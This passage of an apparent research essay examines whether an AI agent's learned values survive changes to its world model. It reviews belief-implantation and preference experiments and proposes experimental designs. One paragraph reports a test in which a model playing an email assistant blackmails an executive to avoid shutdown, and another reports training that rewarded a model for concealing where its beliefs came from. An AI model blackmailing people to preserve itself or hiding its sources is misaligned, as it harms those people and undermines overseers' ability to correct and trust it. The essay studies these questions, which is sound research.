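Researchers can also put specific claims about the world in a prompt, though earlier experiments suggest that this produces shallower beliefs than finetuning does. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) put false facts, such as that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995, in a labelled slot in the system prompt. When the original Qwen3-8B went along with the fact, it almost always cited the source of the information. After a user challenged it twice, it still asserted the fact in only 0.6% of conversations.

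They also used a Jacobian lens, which translates the model's internal activations into words. At each point they counted how many of the ten most prominent words were terms like "false" or "wrong". Just after the model had read the slot, the average count was 0.534 for false facts and 0.007 for true ones. The model seems to have complied with the prompt while still representing the fact as false.

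To produce deeper beliefs, Sutradhar and Roger finetuned the model on documents about roughly 1,000 facts, with each document preceded by its fact in the slot. When they gave this version a false fact it had never trained on, the count of words like "false" fell to 0.013. The model kept asserting false facts through both challenges in 47% of conversations. Further training that rewarded it for using the fact without mentioning the prompt raised that share to 55%. But that training also rewarded the model for hiding its source, so the final version's behaviour is weaker evidence of belief.

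The method is useful for studying values because the network is finetuned only once. Researchers can then compare the same network with and without a new fact, so any damage from training affects both sides. Results were less promising for a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, which used the facts in about 90% of answers to simple questions, but at most 20% of its answers did so without citing the prompt.

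Sutradhar and Roger tried this in a scenario where an AI email assistant can blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. The original Qwen3.6-27B blackmailed him in 121 of 240 runs, and the version with both kinds of training did so in 33 of 240, so the training had a large effect. Telling the trained version that the mailbox was real made no clear difference. It blackmailed him in 8 of 120 runs with that fact and 13 of 120 without it. But the model rarely suggested that it was in a test to begin with, so the fact may have had little to change. They also don't claim that the model believed facts about its own situation.

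### New structure that a model doesn't use

A prompt can also place familiar words in a new structure, which is closer to an ontology shift than a false date is. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) assigned unrelated words to the squares of a hidden grid, then showed models a long list of words produced by moving at random from square to square. The models' internal representations of the words gradually came to match the grid's layout.

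To see whether the models could use the grid, the researchers gave them examples of a rule, such as matching each word to the one two squares below it, and asked them to apply it to a new word. The open-weight models reached only about 40% accuracy even on 4 × 4 grids, where they did better. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates, some of them exceeded 75% on the same grids, so the weaker result wasn't just a failure to understand the rule. Advanced reasoning models had some success but were not reliable.

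The open-weight models therefore contained the new structure without reliably using it. If researchers reorganised a model's concept of diamond in this way and its preferences stayed the same, that might be only because the model wasn't using the new concept. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) reports that a few demonstrations can get models to use representations like these, so an experiment on values could include demonstrations and check that the model then uses the new concept.

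### Worlds with different physics

*Mars* (2024) introduced a survival game that breaks ordinary expectations. For example, mining stone can yield wood. *WALL-E 2.0* (2025) explains that the game can change the terrain, the conditions for survival and the materials each task requires. All the baseline agents did worse in the altered worlds. When the required materials changed, an agent that relied on a library of stored skills earned a reward of 1.5, while another agent, ReAct, earned 5.0.

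*MaD Physics* (2026) tested how well four Gemini models could investigate physical systems and predict their behavior. The models generally did worse when the physics was altered, though their predictions were often inaccurate even under normal physics. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) includes a scene where lighter objects fall faster, another where red spheres attract each other, and a control scene with ordinary physics.

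These studies measure reward, prediction or the discovery of hidden laws. A search found no experiments that also measured agents' goals in worlds with altered physics or altered kinds of object. Success is not a reliable measure of those goals. An agent in *Mars* might collect less wood because it looks in the wrong places, even though it wants wood as much as ever, while another might collect plenty only because it was instructed to.

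Many of the altered laws, such as the one that makes lighter objects fall faster, also only add new facts about existing kinds of object. The attraction between red spheres is closer to an ontology shift, because it turns a difference in colour into a difference between physical kinds. Researchers could take an agent that had learned to value spheres in an ordinary world, move it to this one, and see which spheres it still pursued. The existing experiment prompts the agent to find and verify any hidden laws, so its behaviour is little evidence of whether a learned value would survive them.

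## Results that both camps can explain

Even a large change in an agent's behaviour gives nobody a reason to switch sides if both camps expected it equally strongly. *The Principle of Predictive Irrelevance*, a statistics paper, states the general rule that data can't discriminate between two models that predict them equally well.

### How far a result should move opinion

Someone's odds on the two views after an experiment equal their odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the result. The figures below are illustrative.

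Suppose someone gives the two camps even odds, and the diamond agent then pursues diamonds less after learning about isotopes. If this result had a 70% chance under the fragile-values view and a 50% chance under the robust-values view, the odds become 0.7 to 0.5, or 1.4 to 1, and the probability of the fragile-values view rises only to 58%. Starting from the same even odds, a result with an 80% chance under the fragile-values view and a 20% chance under the robust-values view would make the odds 4 to 1 and raise that probability to 80%.

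A test separates the two views less well when the intervention sometimes fails to change the world model and nobody notices. Suppose an outcome has an 80% chance on the fragile view and a 20% chance on the robust view when the intervention works, and a 30% chance on either view when it fails. If it fails in 40% of runs, the outcome's overall probability is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60 on the fragile view and 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.24 on the robust view. The failures lower the likelihood ratio from 4 to 2.5.

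| Illustrative case | Chance on the fragile view | Chance on the robust view | Likelihood ratio | Fragile view, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A drop that neither camp would find surprising | 70% | 50% | 1.4 | 58% |
| An outcome on which the camps disagree | 80% | 20% | 4 | 80% |
| The same outcome, with 40% of interventions failing unnoticed | 60% | 24% | 2.5 | 71% |
| The same, with a check that catches three quarters of the failures | 73% | 21% | 3.4 | 77% |

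Repeating a weak test helps if the results are independent. Four results with a likelihood ratio of 1.4 each multiply to about 3.8, nearly as good as one result with a ratio of 4. But if the results come from four models trained on the same gloomy documents, they are closer to one result counted four times.

A camp can also weaken a test by making its prediction too vague. Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022), in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, borrow an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl. One theory predicts rain on three days of next month, and another predicts rain on the third, fourth and seventh. In a 30-day month, 4,060 patterns of rain would fit the first forecast and only one would fit the second. "The value will break, scatter or change referent" is similarly vague. A more precise prediction, such as "the second assistant will stop protecting people and the first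 will not", would be much more impressive if it came true.

### What the ratio leaves out

Mayo (2025) objects in *Severe Testing* that a poor test can produce a high likelihood ratio. The ratio depends only on the data and the two hypotheses, not on how someone chose them. For Mayo, data support a hypothesis only if the test would probably have shown the hypothesis to be false if it were false.

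For example, a researcher might test ten values and report only the one that weakened. If each value had a 20% chance of weakening on the robust view, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would weaken is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. On the fragile view, it is nearly 100%. The reported result alone favours the fragile view by 4 to 1, but finding at least one weakened value favours it by only about 1.1 to 1. A defender of likelihood ratios can rightly reply that the other nine results each favoured the robust view by 4 to 1 and should be counted, but readers can make that correction only if they know about the omitted results.

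A camp can also adjust its hypothesis to fit the data after seeing the results. Mayo quotes the statistician Barnard, who pointed out that there is always a rival hypothesis on which "things just had to turn out the way they actually did". If honesty survives a shift and kindness doesn't, a supporter of the fragile view could claim afterwards that it had always implied this.

Both camps may also be wrong. Suppose 30% of the swans in a sample are white. This is far more probable if 90% of all swans are white than if every swan is black, but it hardly supports the 90% figure. Similarly, if retraining weakens all of a model's preferences, including those unrelated to the new ontology, the result may favour the fragile view over the robust one and still be better explained by simple training damage. Researchers need to assign probabilities to such mundane explanations too.

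### Five ambiguous results

The experiments on editing, retraining and environment changes keep producing results that each camp can explain in its own way.

| Result | How the robust-values camp can explain it | How the fragile-values camp can explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The value stays put | It carried over | The model never adopted the new ontology |
| The agent behaves differently | It has found new means to the same end | The value now has another referent |
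| The agent obtains less of what it valued | It has become less competent | The value has weakened |
| The agent expresses different values | The training evoked another character | The new ontology broke the old values |
| The agent states new preferences but acts as before | The value still governs its choices | The value is breaking, and the old actions are habits |

#### The value stays put

If a value survives, researchers need a manipulation check that requires the model to use the new ontology in the same kind of task as the value test. The check should include some pressure. Sutradhar and Roger found that false beliefs produced by their prompt-based method held up less well under repeated challenges than beliefs from ordinary synthetic document finetuning, for which they trained a separate model on 10,000 documents per fact.

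Slocum and colleagues report that the documents' effectiveness depends most on whether they agree with one another and directly reinforce the claim. How credible the sources seem makes little difference, so attributing the new physics to a famous university probably wouldn't help much.

#### The agent finds new means

An agent that learns something useful should change its plans even if its values stay the same. The simplest control is to offer it a diamond or a game of chess directly, so that it doesn't need a plan. Where that isn't possible, researchers can measure what the agent expects from each option and calculate what an agent with the old value would choose. Kumar and colleagues' trust game allowed a similar comparison between expected returns and the money that models sent.

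A comparison agent can also learn the same practical lesson without the new ontology. Suppose one agent learns that heavy stones slowly decay because they contain carbon-14, and another learns only that heavy stones slowly decay. Both have the same reason to avoid heavy stones. If only the agent that learned about isotopes also loses interest in ordinary diamonds, the practical lesson can't explain that loss of interest.

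#### Competence drops

In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) trained small language models and tracked whether they followed "Sue cried because" with "she". One model trained on web text got 94% of such items right early in training and almost none by the end. It still answered perfectly on items like "Tom cried because", where the gender-agreement rule and the general preference for "he" in the training text give the same answer. These items are a good control for lost competence because they show that the model could still handle the sentence, even though the preference for "he" had displaced the rule.

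An experiment on values could use the same two kinds of trial. In some, the diamond lies on the shortest route out of the maze, so the agent's old value and its other motives favour the same path. In others, reaching the diamond requires a detour. An agent that fails both kinds of trial has probably lost competence, whereas one that skips the diamond only in the detour trials has probably come to value it less.

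The fragile-values camp expects that retraining on old material won't reliably restore a broken value. Li and Sreedhar found a similar failure with a pronoun rule, without any ontology shift. Replacing the evidence for the rule with counter-evidence reliably destroyed it. When they added supporting examples to the web text, up to three times as densely as in a set of children's stories where the rule survived, no model recovered in a way that passed their controls. A value removed by ordinary training might also resist restoration, so researchers should remove the same value from another copy of the model by ordinary training and compare how well each copy recovers.

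#### Another character appears

Researchers can separate the effects of a new ontology from those of a new character by varying the two independently. They would write four sets of documents, one for each combination of old or new physics with a kind or callous narrator. If models trained on the callous narrator lose their concern for people whichever physics they learned, the character is responsible. This comparison is needed because a single character can combine physics with hostility to people, as Hahm and colleagues' quantum physicist who wanted to conquer humanity did.

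#### Words and actions disagree

*Alignment Revisited* (2025) distinguishes the principles a language model gives in reply to general questions (its stated preferences) from the choices it makes in concrete scenarios (its revealed preferences). The size of the gap between them depends on how researchers ask. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), letting models answer abstract questions neutrally filtered out weak preferences, and the remaining ones matched the models' forced choices in scenarios much better. When models could answer neutrally in the scenarios, many consistently chose "Depends" or "Equal Preference", and the correlation between stated and revealed preferences fell to around zero or below.

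If a researcher changed the answer format between the tests before and after a shift, an intact value could appear broken, or a broken one could go unnoticed. To control for this, both tests should use both formats and include choices that have consequences. If the results conflict, the choices should count for more, because a learned value is an influence on choices. To rule out habit, some of those choices should be unlike any the agent has faced before.

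### "The model was not capable enough"

When values survive a shift in a small network, the fragile-values camp can reply that the network was too simple to have a real crisis. The camp had a basis for this reply before the result, because Armstrong, on AXRP, had already linked extreme ontology changes to Soares's sharp left turn. Researchers should accept that a maze-running network that never reached that point can't refute someone who predicted trouble only beyond it.

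If both views make learned values equally likely to survive in a small network, they also make them equally likely to fail, because the two probabilities add up to 1 on each view. So anyone who dismisses survival in small networks as irrelevant can't consistently cite failures in them as evidence.

The reply makes the claim untestable if nobody states how capable a model must be, or if that threshold rises after every result. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) describes a procedure that could help, though it was designed to stop researchers from adjusting prompts and settings until a language model gives the answer they want. Researchers publish the whole experiment and the rules for which future models qualify, then run it on the first qualifying model released. The rules can include a minimum benchmark score, and they must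 be precise enough for an outsider to apply. When Thomas and colleagues tried this, six of the seven set-ups that had produced a false result on the previous model did not produce one on the new model.

Tests of ontology shifts could include only models that can explain, unprompted, how their preferences would apply in a new ontology. If such a model's values survived the shift, the fragile-values camp could no longer say that the model was incapable of reflection. If its values did not survive, the cause would remain uncertain, because a new model differs from its predecessor in training as well as capability. If the camp limits its claim to superintelligence, the claim may still be true, but no experiment on current models can test it directly.

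### "What changed was never a real value"

When a value seems to break, the robust-values camp can likewise reply that the agent never learned it, and sometimes this is correct. The CoinRun agents that ignored the coin had learned to run to the end of the level rather than to value coins. If researchers mistake a by-product of training for a value, it will seem to break as soon as circumstances change.

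The reply that something was never a value is legitimate if it rests on evidence other than the break itself. For example, tests before the shift might show that the agent approached diamonds only when they were shiny, or only when a reward sensor was in view. But if the only evidence is that the supposed value didn't survive, the reply makes the claim that values survive untestable. Ruthenis's suggestion to define values by their robustness has this problem.

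Researchers can turn a doubtful use of this reply into a prediction. Suppose they identify 20 values in advance by agreed tests, and eight break. The robust-values camp may say that those eight were never real, but it should then name the feature that set them apart and use it to predict which of the next 20 will break. If it can't, its claim gives little reassurance to anyone who relies on an AI system, since nobody could tell beforehand which of the system's apparent values were real.

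The fragile-values camp can similarly say that whatever survived was only a reflex. A good test of this is whether the agent, before the shift, gave things up for the supposed value and found new ways to obtain it, since an agent that did both had more than a reflex.

### Making rivals commit in advance

Preregistration means publishing hypotheses, measures and analyses before collecting data. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, shows how much freedom researchers have without it. Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an arbitrary number to pull later estimates toward it. The 2,430 versions of the experiment varied the model, the prompt, the questions and the treatment of outliers, and the results ranged from strong anchoring to strong effects in the opposite direction. A researcher could have picked several models that agreed and presented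 their agreement as a robust finding. In the preregistration template, Vaccaro therefore also asks researchers how many prompts and models they tried beforehand.

A preregistered test can still be unfair to the side that didn't design it. *Teams of Rivals* (American Scientist, 2025) recommends adversarial collaboration, in which the rivals design the test together, because open-science practices alone can't fully resolve contradictory findings.

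The best-known recent example tested two theories of consciousness against each other. Integrated information theory locates consciousness mainly toward the back of the brain, while global neuronal workspace theory gives the prefrontal cortex, at the front, a central role. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023), in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*, published the predictions before the results. Supporters of each theory had agreed on what would count as passing or failing, how central each prediction was and how to interpret it. Researchers committed to neither theory then collected and analysed data from 256 people, as Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) report in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

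Workspace theory had predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when an image appeared and another when it vanished, but the second was generally missing. The theory's supporters couldn't easily blame insensitive equipment, because the same region had responded strongly when the image appeared and other regions responded when it vanished. The researchers also failed to find the sustained synchronisation at the back of the brain that integrated information theory required. That failure was easier to dispute, because they had only 12 electrodes in the relevant early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex.

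Experiments on values need evidence that their tests can detect the loss of a value. Before reporting that a value survived, researchers could run the test on a copy of the model from which they had deliberately trained the value away. If the test doesn't detect that loss, finding no change in the original model is weak evidence that the value survived.

Before such an experiment, each camp would have to put in writing:

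- which value the agent has, what its referent is and how both sides identified it;
- what would show that the world model had changed;
- how capable the agent must be for the prediction to apply;
- which measure decides the matter if several disagree;
- the probability of each possible outcome, including a partial loss.

The robust-values camp may find the first of these hard. *Are Values Robust?*, an EA Forum post requesting evidence on either side, included example definitions of its terms, with a caveat that they might not be accurate.

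The agreement should also cover runs that go wrong. Li and Sreedhar classed a prediction as unscoreable, rather than passed or failed, if a measurement didn't meet its preconditions or if an edit to the training text damaged unrelated abilities. A failed manipulation check could also make a prediction unscoreable. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), a related study of whether different networks form similar representations, lists the outcome of every preregistered prediction, including those that failed.

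Sometimes the protocol is faulty. *Patching the Protocol* (Chen, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment in which a language model had to design payments for 20 workers. The rules required at least 3 units for each worker, or 60 in total, but the budget was 50. Every design would have failed, and the researchers could have concluded that language models can't design payment schemes. A trial run revealed the mistake before the experiment began. Chen and colleagues recommend recording each repair in a dated log, leaving the success criteria unchanged, and specifying in advance which middling outcomes can't be reported as successes. They base this on only three repairs in their own research.

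Even a well-run collaboration may not produce a concession. Isch, Tetlock and Clark questioned 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025). About 34% reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated. Isch and colleagues knew of no case in which one side admitted thorough defeat. Their sample included only people who had finished or nearly finished a project. The participants advised appointing a neutral arbiter and agreeing beforehand to publish whatever the result. If the camps have also written down how probable they consider each result, outsiders can calculate the likelihood ratio even if neither camp concedes.

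## Designs on which the predictions diverge

To separate the views, researchers need to take an agent whose value they have already identified and change its ontology in a way that makes the views' predictions about its choices differ. Six designs could do this. The figures in the proposed experiments are all illustrative, but those from published work are real results.

### Design 1: split a valued kind in two

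Researchers train many agents to value one kind of object, teach each agent that the kind is really two kinds, and test whether the agent then values one of them, both or neither. The fragile-values camp has good reason to expect damage to the value, because the agent's training doesn't determine which of the two kinds it should value.

#### The stones and the scale

The agents are small networks that move around rooms, like those of Brown and Young, and collect stones. Each has a camera and a scale. Besides choosing moves, each network predicts what the stones will do next, so researchers can train its world model without giving it any reward. There are three kinds of stone:

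- Diamonds earn a reward of 1. Half are light and half are heavy, but they all look the same.
- Garnets earn a reward of 0.5 and all have the same medium weight.
- Pebbles earn nothing. Half are light and half are heavy.

In the first stage the scale is off, so the agent can't tell light diamonds from heavy ones. Researchers train 200 networks from different random starting weights until each one takes a diamond over a garnet in about 90% of trials.

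In the second stage, half the episodes continue as before, with rewards and no scale. In the other half, the scale works, nothing earns a reward, and the network only learns to predict. It now learns that light and heavy diamonds differ in five other ways, such as how far they roll, whether they trip a pressure plate and whether they crack when heated. The agent keeps using its diamond value throughout, as the co-adaptation view requires, but rewards never train its behavior when it has information about a diamond's weight.

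One hundred networks receive this training. The other hundred, the comparison networks, receive the same amount, but researchers assign the scale readings and the five behaviours to diamonds at random, so the training doesn't favour representing two kinds of diamond.

#### Checking the split and measuring choices

A network that represents two kinds of diamond should be able to infer one of a diamond's properties from another. For the manipulation check, researchers show it a cracked diamond with the scale off and ask how far the stone will roll. It passes if it correctly answers 90% of such questions about pairs of properties that never appeared together in training.

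The network might still ignore the split when it chooses stones, much as Slocum and colleagues' model used a false law of gravity in some tasks and rejected it in others. To test this without changing the original networks' values, researchers also train a copy of each network in rooms where only a heavy diamond opens the exit and a crack is the only sign of which diamonds are heavy. If the network can use the split in its choices, its copy should learn to pick the heavy diamonds much faster than a copy of a comparison network.

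Researchers then freeze the original network, turn on the scale and offer the agent two stones at equal distances. They run 100 trials with each of four pairs: light diamond against heavy diamond, light diamond against garnet, heavy diamond against garnet, and light pebble against heavy pebble. The first pair shows which kind of diamond the agent favours, and the garnet pairs show how much it still values each kind. The pebble pair shows whether it prefers light or heavy stones in general.

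| View (all figures illustrative) | Takes the favoured half over a garnet | Takes the other half over a garnet | Spread between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile-values | 85% | 35% | 41 points |
| Co-adaptation | 89% | 83% | 13 points |
| Natural-abstraction | 90% | 87% | 9 points |
| Mechanism-based, if the value reads the diamonds' shared look | 90% | 90% | 5 points |
| Mechanism-based, if the value reads a representation that splits | 85% | 35% | 41 points |
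| Comparison networks, on every view | 90% | 90% | 5 points |

The spread is the standard deviation, across runs, of how often an agent takes a light diamond over a heavy one. If an agent takes one kind of diamond over a garnet 85% of the time and the other kind 35% of the time, it should take the first kind over the second about 91% of the time, provided its choices fit the Elo formula. If half the runs favour light diamonds and half favour heavy ones, their rates for light diamonds cluster around 91% and 9%, giving a spread of about 41 points. The comparison networks' spread of 5 points is what chance produces in 100 trials of an even choice.

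The average alone would not distinguish agents that each abandoned half of what they valued from agents that cared equally about both halves. Both groups would take light diamonds in 50% of trials overall.

The experiment also needs many runs. If each half is equally likely to win, there is a one in four chance that three runs will all favour the same half. Networks that look identical in training can also behave very differently outside it. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) reports the results of finetuning the language model BERT 100 times on the same data. On familiar examples, the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On sentences that swapped subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", they scored between 0% and 66.2%.

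A spread close to that of the comparison networks, with both halves still beating garnets, would count against the fragile-values view. A spread above 30 points would count against both the co-adaptation and natural-abstraction views. Such a spread would also count against the mechanism-based view if researchers could not tell which networks would drop a half from what each network's value depended on beforehand. If every run favoured the same half, the value would have narrowed in the same way across runs, which neither camp would have predicted.

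The main difficulty is that the rewards were ambiguous even before the ontology changed. McCoy and colleagues' copies diverged from one another without any change of ontology, and the agents here might too. Researchers therefore need a third group of 100 networks that learn about the two kinds of diamond from the start but are still rewarded only in episodes without the scale. If these networks diverge as widely, the ontology shift isn't the cause.

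#### A version for language models

*Story Imprinting* (2026) gave the language model Kimi-K2.6 a new preference by finetuning it on stories in which a helpful character likes Latin and dislikes botany. The probability that the model chose a Latin task over a botany task rose from 36% to 81%. Researchers could use the same method to make a model prefer an invented language, then train it on documents in which scholars discover that the texts attributed to that language come from two unrelated languages.

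Baines and colleagues' shipping experiments are close to design 1. When the two rules disagreed, the model that had read documents about choosing the cheapest crew chose it 92% of the time. The rate was 46% if 2% of the model's finetuning examples had favoured the charter. The experiments differ from design 1 because the documents had told each model which rule to prefer, and because no kind split in two.

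Baines and colleagues also set the price of the charter's crew at various multiples of the cheapest crew's price, to see how much a model would pay to follow the charter. Researchers could do something similar in the experiment with stones by moving the garnet closer and the diamond further away.

### How far concept extrapolation has got

Stuart Armstrong has approached the same problem by trying to build systems whose goals extend sensibly after a split. In *Concept Extrapolation*, Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) define the term as safely extending a concept, feature or goal from one context to a more general one. It is meant to deal with model splintering, in which features or concepts shift as the world changes.

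On AXRP, Armstrong said that some concepts have one successor and others have several. After relativity, energy and inertial mass each had one clear successor. The old idea of temperature has at least two, a quantity in physics and the feeling of being hot or cold. Design 1 resembles the temperature case. Researchers could make it more like the energy case by having heavy diamonds turn out to behave exactly like quartz, which would give light diamonds a better claim to the name. In that version, the robust-values camp should be more confident that runs will agree.

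Armstrong also described a task in which a classifier sees one digit above another. In training, both are zeros or both are ones. People see two features that could explain the labels, the top digit and the bottom digit, but each curve of each digit would explain them just as well. New images could distinguish the top digit from the bottom one by pairing a zero with a one, or the left half of a digit from the right half by joining the left half of a zero to the right half of a one. The kinds that an agent ends up with after a split therefore depend on what it sees during the shift, so every network in design 1 needs to see the same stones.

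Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, turned this into an algorithm called ACE:

1. Train two or more classifiers on labelled examples in which the candidate features always coincide.
2. Give them unlabelled examples in which the features sometimes come apart.
3. Find the examples on which the classifiers are already most likely to disagree. If one gives a 30% chance that a stone is a diamond and the other gives 80%, the probability that the first says no and the second says yes is 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%.
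4. Train them to disagree more confidently on those examples while still fitting the labelled ones, and repeat.
5. Use a few new labels to pick the classifier that has learned the intended concept.

ACE needs a minimum estimate of how often the features predict different labels. On six image and text datasets, a version that assumed at least 10% beat the other methods when the true figure was 10%. A version that assumed 50% did best when the true figure was 50% or more, but did poorly below that. *Unraveling the key components of OOD generalization via diversification* found a similar sensitivity in this family of methods. Using the second-best learning algorithm for a given set of unlabelled data could lower accuracy by 20 percentage points, and adding more hypotheses didn't help.

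In *CoinRun*, Armstrong and colleagues applied ACE to an agent that had trained with the coin always at the right-hand end. The agent explored 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, without receiving any reward. ACE then produced two candidate reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the end. A person could choose between them by looking at two pictures. After further training on the coin version, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 59.13% for a standard agent. Without a human choice, an agent that pursued the average of the two candidates got it in 65.42%.

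ACE's results are good evidence that an algorithm can find the different things a goal might refer to, at least for yes-or-no classifiers and one simple game. They aren't evidence about how an ordinary agent's values change on their own, because ACE writes new reward functions and retrains the agent on them. Armstrong called the difficulty of extending human values "far more an experimental question than it is a theoretical one".

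### Design 2: compare a natural category with an arbitrary one

The co-adaptation and natural-abstraction views lead to nearly the same predictions in design 1. Researchers can separate them by testing two values under the same shift, one for a natural category and one for an arbitrary category.

One group of agents earns rewards for choosing diamonds, and the other for choosing stones with an even serial number stamped on one face, a category that fails Wentworth and Lorell's redundancy condition. Both groups see the same stones, earn the same number of rewards and train until they choose their target 90% of the time. Researchers then replace the camera with an X-ray sensor that shows crystal structure instead of colour and shine but keeps the serial numbers legible. The networks learn to predict the new images without rewards, and have to represent every stone in new terms.

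On the natural-abstraction view, choices of diamonds might fall from 90% to 84% and choices of even-numbered stones from 90% to 55%. The important figure is the difference between the two drops, here 29 points. On the co-adaptation view, a sudden change without rewards should reduce both by about the same amount, perhaps 30 points, so the difference would be close to zero. That result would count against the natural-abstraction view. To test co-adaptation, researchers would repeat the experiment with a gradual change and continued rewards. If the diamond value survived but the value for even numbers still did not, that would count against co-adaptation.

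The mechanism-based view predicts that each value survives if the X-ray images still activate the features it depends on, whether or not its category is natural. If values based on natural categories consistently survived better than others whose inputs were equally intact, that would be evidence against this view. The fragile-values view makes no firm prediction, because the new sensor changes how diamonds are described without splitting the category. If both values survived, that would be evidence only against the expectation that any large shift does damage.

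Before the shift, researchers should match the two values in strength, training time and reliability. For the shift itself, they need only make sure that the new images contain the information about both categories. They should not adjust the X-ray sensor until a fresh network could recognise both equally easily, because easier recovery in a new world model may be the advantage that the natural-abstraction view attributes to diamonds, and removing it would bias the test.

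The nearest published evidence is about how preferences spread. In *Story Imprinting*, a model finetuned to like Latin chose Ancient Greek over zoology 84% of the time, compared with 28% for a model finetuned to dislike Latin. The effect was weaker for spreadsheets, where a model that liked them chose tasks about investing over tasks about celebrations and gifts 50% of the time, compared with 37% for a model that disliked them. These preferences seem to apply to fairly broad, sensible categories, but the experiments did not test a shift or an arbitrary category, such as tasks whose descriptions have an even number of words.

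### Design 3: vary the pace and the order

Co-adaptation is mostly a claim about an agent's learning history, so researchers can test it by changing when the agent learns things while keeping what it learns the same.

Suppose researchers have 10,000 documents that treat carbon as a basic kind, 10,000 that divide it into isotopes, and a fixed set of rewarded examples that teach an agent to value diamonds. In a sudden shift, the agent reads all the old documents and then all the new ones. In a gradual shift, the proportion of new documents rises steadily from zero to 100%. Some agents learn the value before the shift and others afterwards. In an extra version of each arm, the researchers hold back some of the rewarded examples and spread them through the shift to keep reinforcing the value.

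The table gives the expected rates for these reinforced versions.

| Chooses the diamond (all figures illustrative) | Fragile-values | Co-adaptation | Natural-abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value learned after the shift | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Value learned first, gradual shift | 55% | 85% | 87% |
| Value learned first, sudden shift | 50% | 55% | 85% |

The gradual arm separates the two camps, and the sudden arm separates co-adaptation from natural abstraction. Equal damage from gradual and sudden shifts would be evidence against co-adaptation. If values survived equally well in all three arms, that would be evidence against the fragile-values view. A large effect of pace on a natural category would be evidence against natural abstraction. The mechanism-based view makes no general prediction about pace, but it would be weakened if two agents had the same representations feeding the value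 and still made very different choices.

Whatever a model learns last tends to have an outsized effect, which makes these designs difficult in practice. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) trained two copies of a partly trained model with about a billion parameters on the same material in opposite orders. The material was 500 million tokens (small chunks of text) of filtered web pages and 500 million of safety text, which contained harmful scenarios, unsafe drafts and critiques. Both copies then received the same instruction training, which taught them to refuse harmful requests, and the same training on people's preferences between answers, which partly undid this.

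| Test of refusing harmful requests | Refusal lost, safety text last | Refusal lost, safety text first |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 2.6 points | 12.7 points |
| BeaverTails | 25.2 points | 44.2 points |
| XSTest-unsafe | 34.8 points | 50.7 points |

The order of training alone made a large difference, although nothing in the experiment changed the models' ontology. In a related comparison, a model that finished pretraining on safety text also refused more harmless requests than one that finished on web text. The lasting effect was therefore a broad tendency to refuse rather than better judgement about harm.

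In design 3, an agent that learns its value first will have read the new documents more recently, and an agent in the gradual arm will have seen old documents later than one in the sudden arm. Researchers can reduce the effect of both differences by ending every arm with the same unrelated material. They also need matching arms in which documents on another subject replace the isotope documents.

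Recency could mislead probes too. *Fresh in memory* (2025) reports that language models' activations encode how recently the models learned something. In one test on Llama-3.1-8B, probes distinguished material from the first and last of six finetuning stages with about 85% accuracy, but did no better than chance when the researchers mixed all the material together during finetuning. A probe that seems to find a cleaner division between old and new concepts after a sudden shift might only be detecting the order of training.

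Even the agents that learn the value after the shift aren't a perfect benchmark, because prior knowledge affects which value forms. In Anthropic's midtraining experiments, a model trained on text about affordability before being finetuned on cheese preferences also came to prefer affordable art, transport and fashion. Similarly, an agent that already knows about isotopes might learn to value only diamonds made of carbon-12.

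Nutter and colleagues came closest to comparing new beliefs learned before a model's preferences formed with those learned after. They trained belief updates into OLMo-3, an open model whose intermediate versions are public, at several points in its development. The model ended up with reasonably definite preferences only when it learned the updates before its training as an assistant. That favours learning about the world first, but they measured how decisively the model chose, not whether any one value still referred to the same thing.

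### Design 4: forecast each value, then swap the old representation back

The mechanism-based view should let researchers predict which values will break. To test this, they start with an agent that has 20 identified values and suppress its features one at a time to find which ones each value depends on. They then publish the probability that each value will break. Finally, they change the agent's world model, check that the change worked, and test all 20 values.

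Suppose eight of the twenty values break. Forecasts can be compared by their Brier score, which is their average squared error, so lower is better. Someone who knew only the overall rate and gave every value a 40% chance of breaking would score 0.24. Suppose the mechanism-based forecast gives ten values an 80% chance and seven of them break, and gives the other ten a 10% chance and one of them breaks. It would score about 0.16. A score of 0.24 or higher would count against the view, or at least against anyone's ability to use it.

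In the second half of the design, researchers show each test scene to both the new network and a saved copy of the old one, then copy the old network's activations for the valued kind into the new network. On the mechanism-based view, this should restore the values that lost that input and leave the others unchanged. Copying in unrelated activations of the same size should have no effect.

If values scatter, as the fragile-values camp expects, restoring the old input may revive them only partly, and differently in each run. If the values returned intact in nearly every run, that would count against this view. On the co-adaptation view, the result depends on timing. Restoring the old input should help soon after the shift, but it should do little good after long training with rewards, because the value should have moved to the new representation by then. Co-adaptation would lose support if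 the old input remained just as effective after that training. The natural-abstraction view suggests forecasting the result from how natural each category is, and it would lose support if that forecast did much worse than the one based on features.

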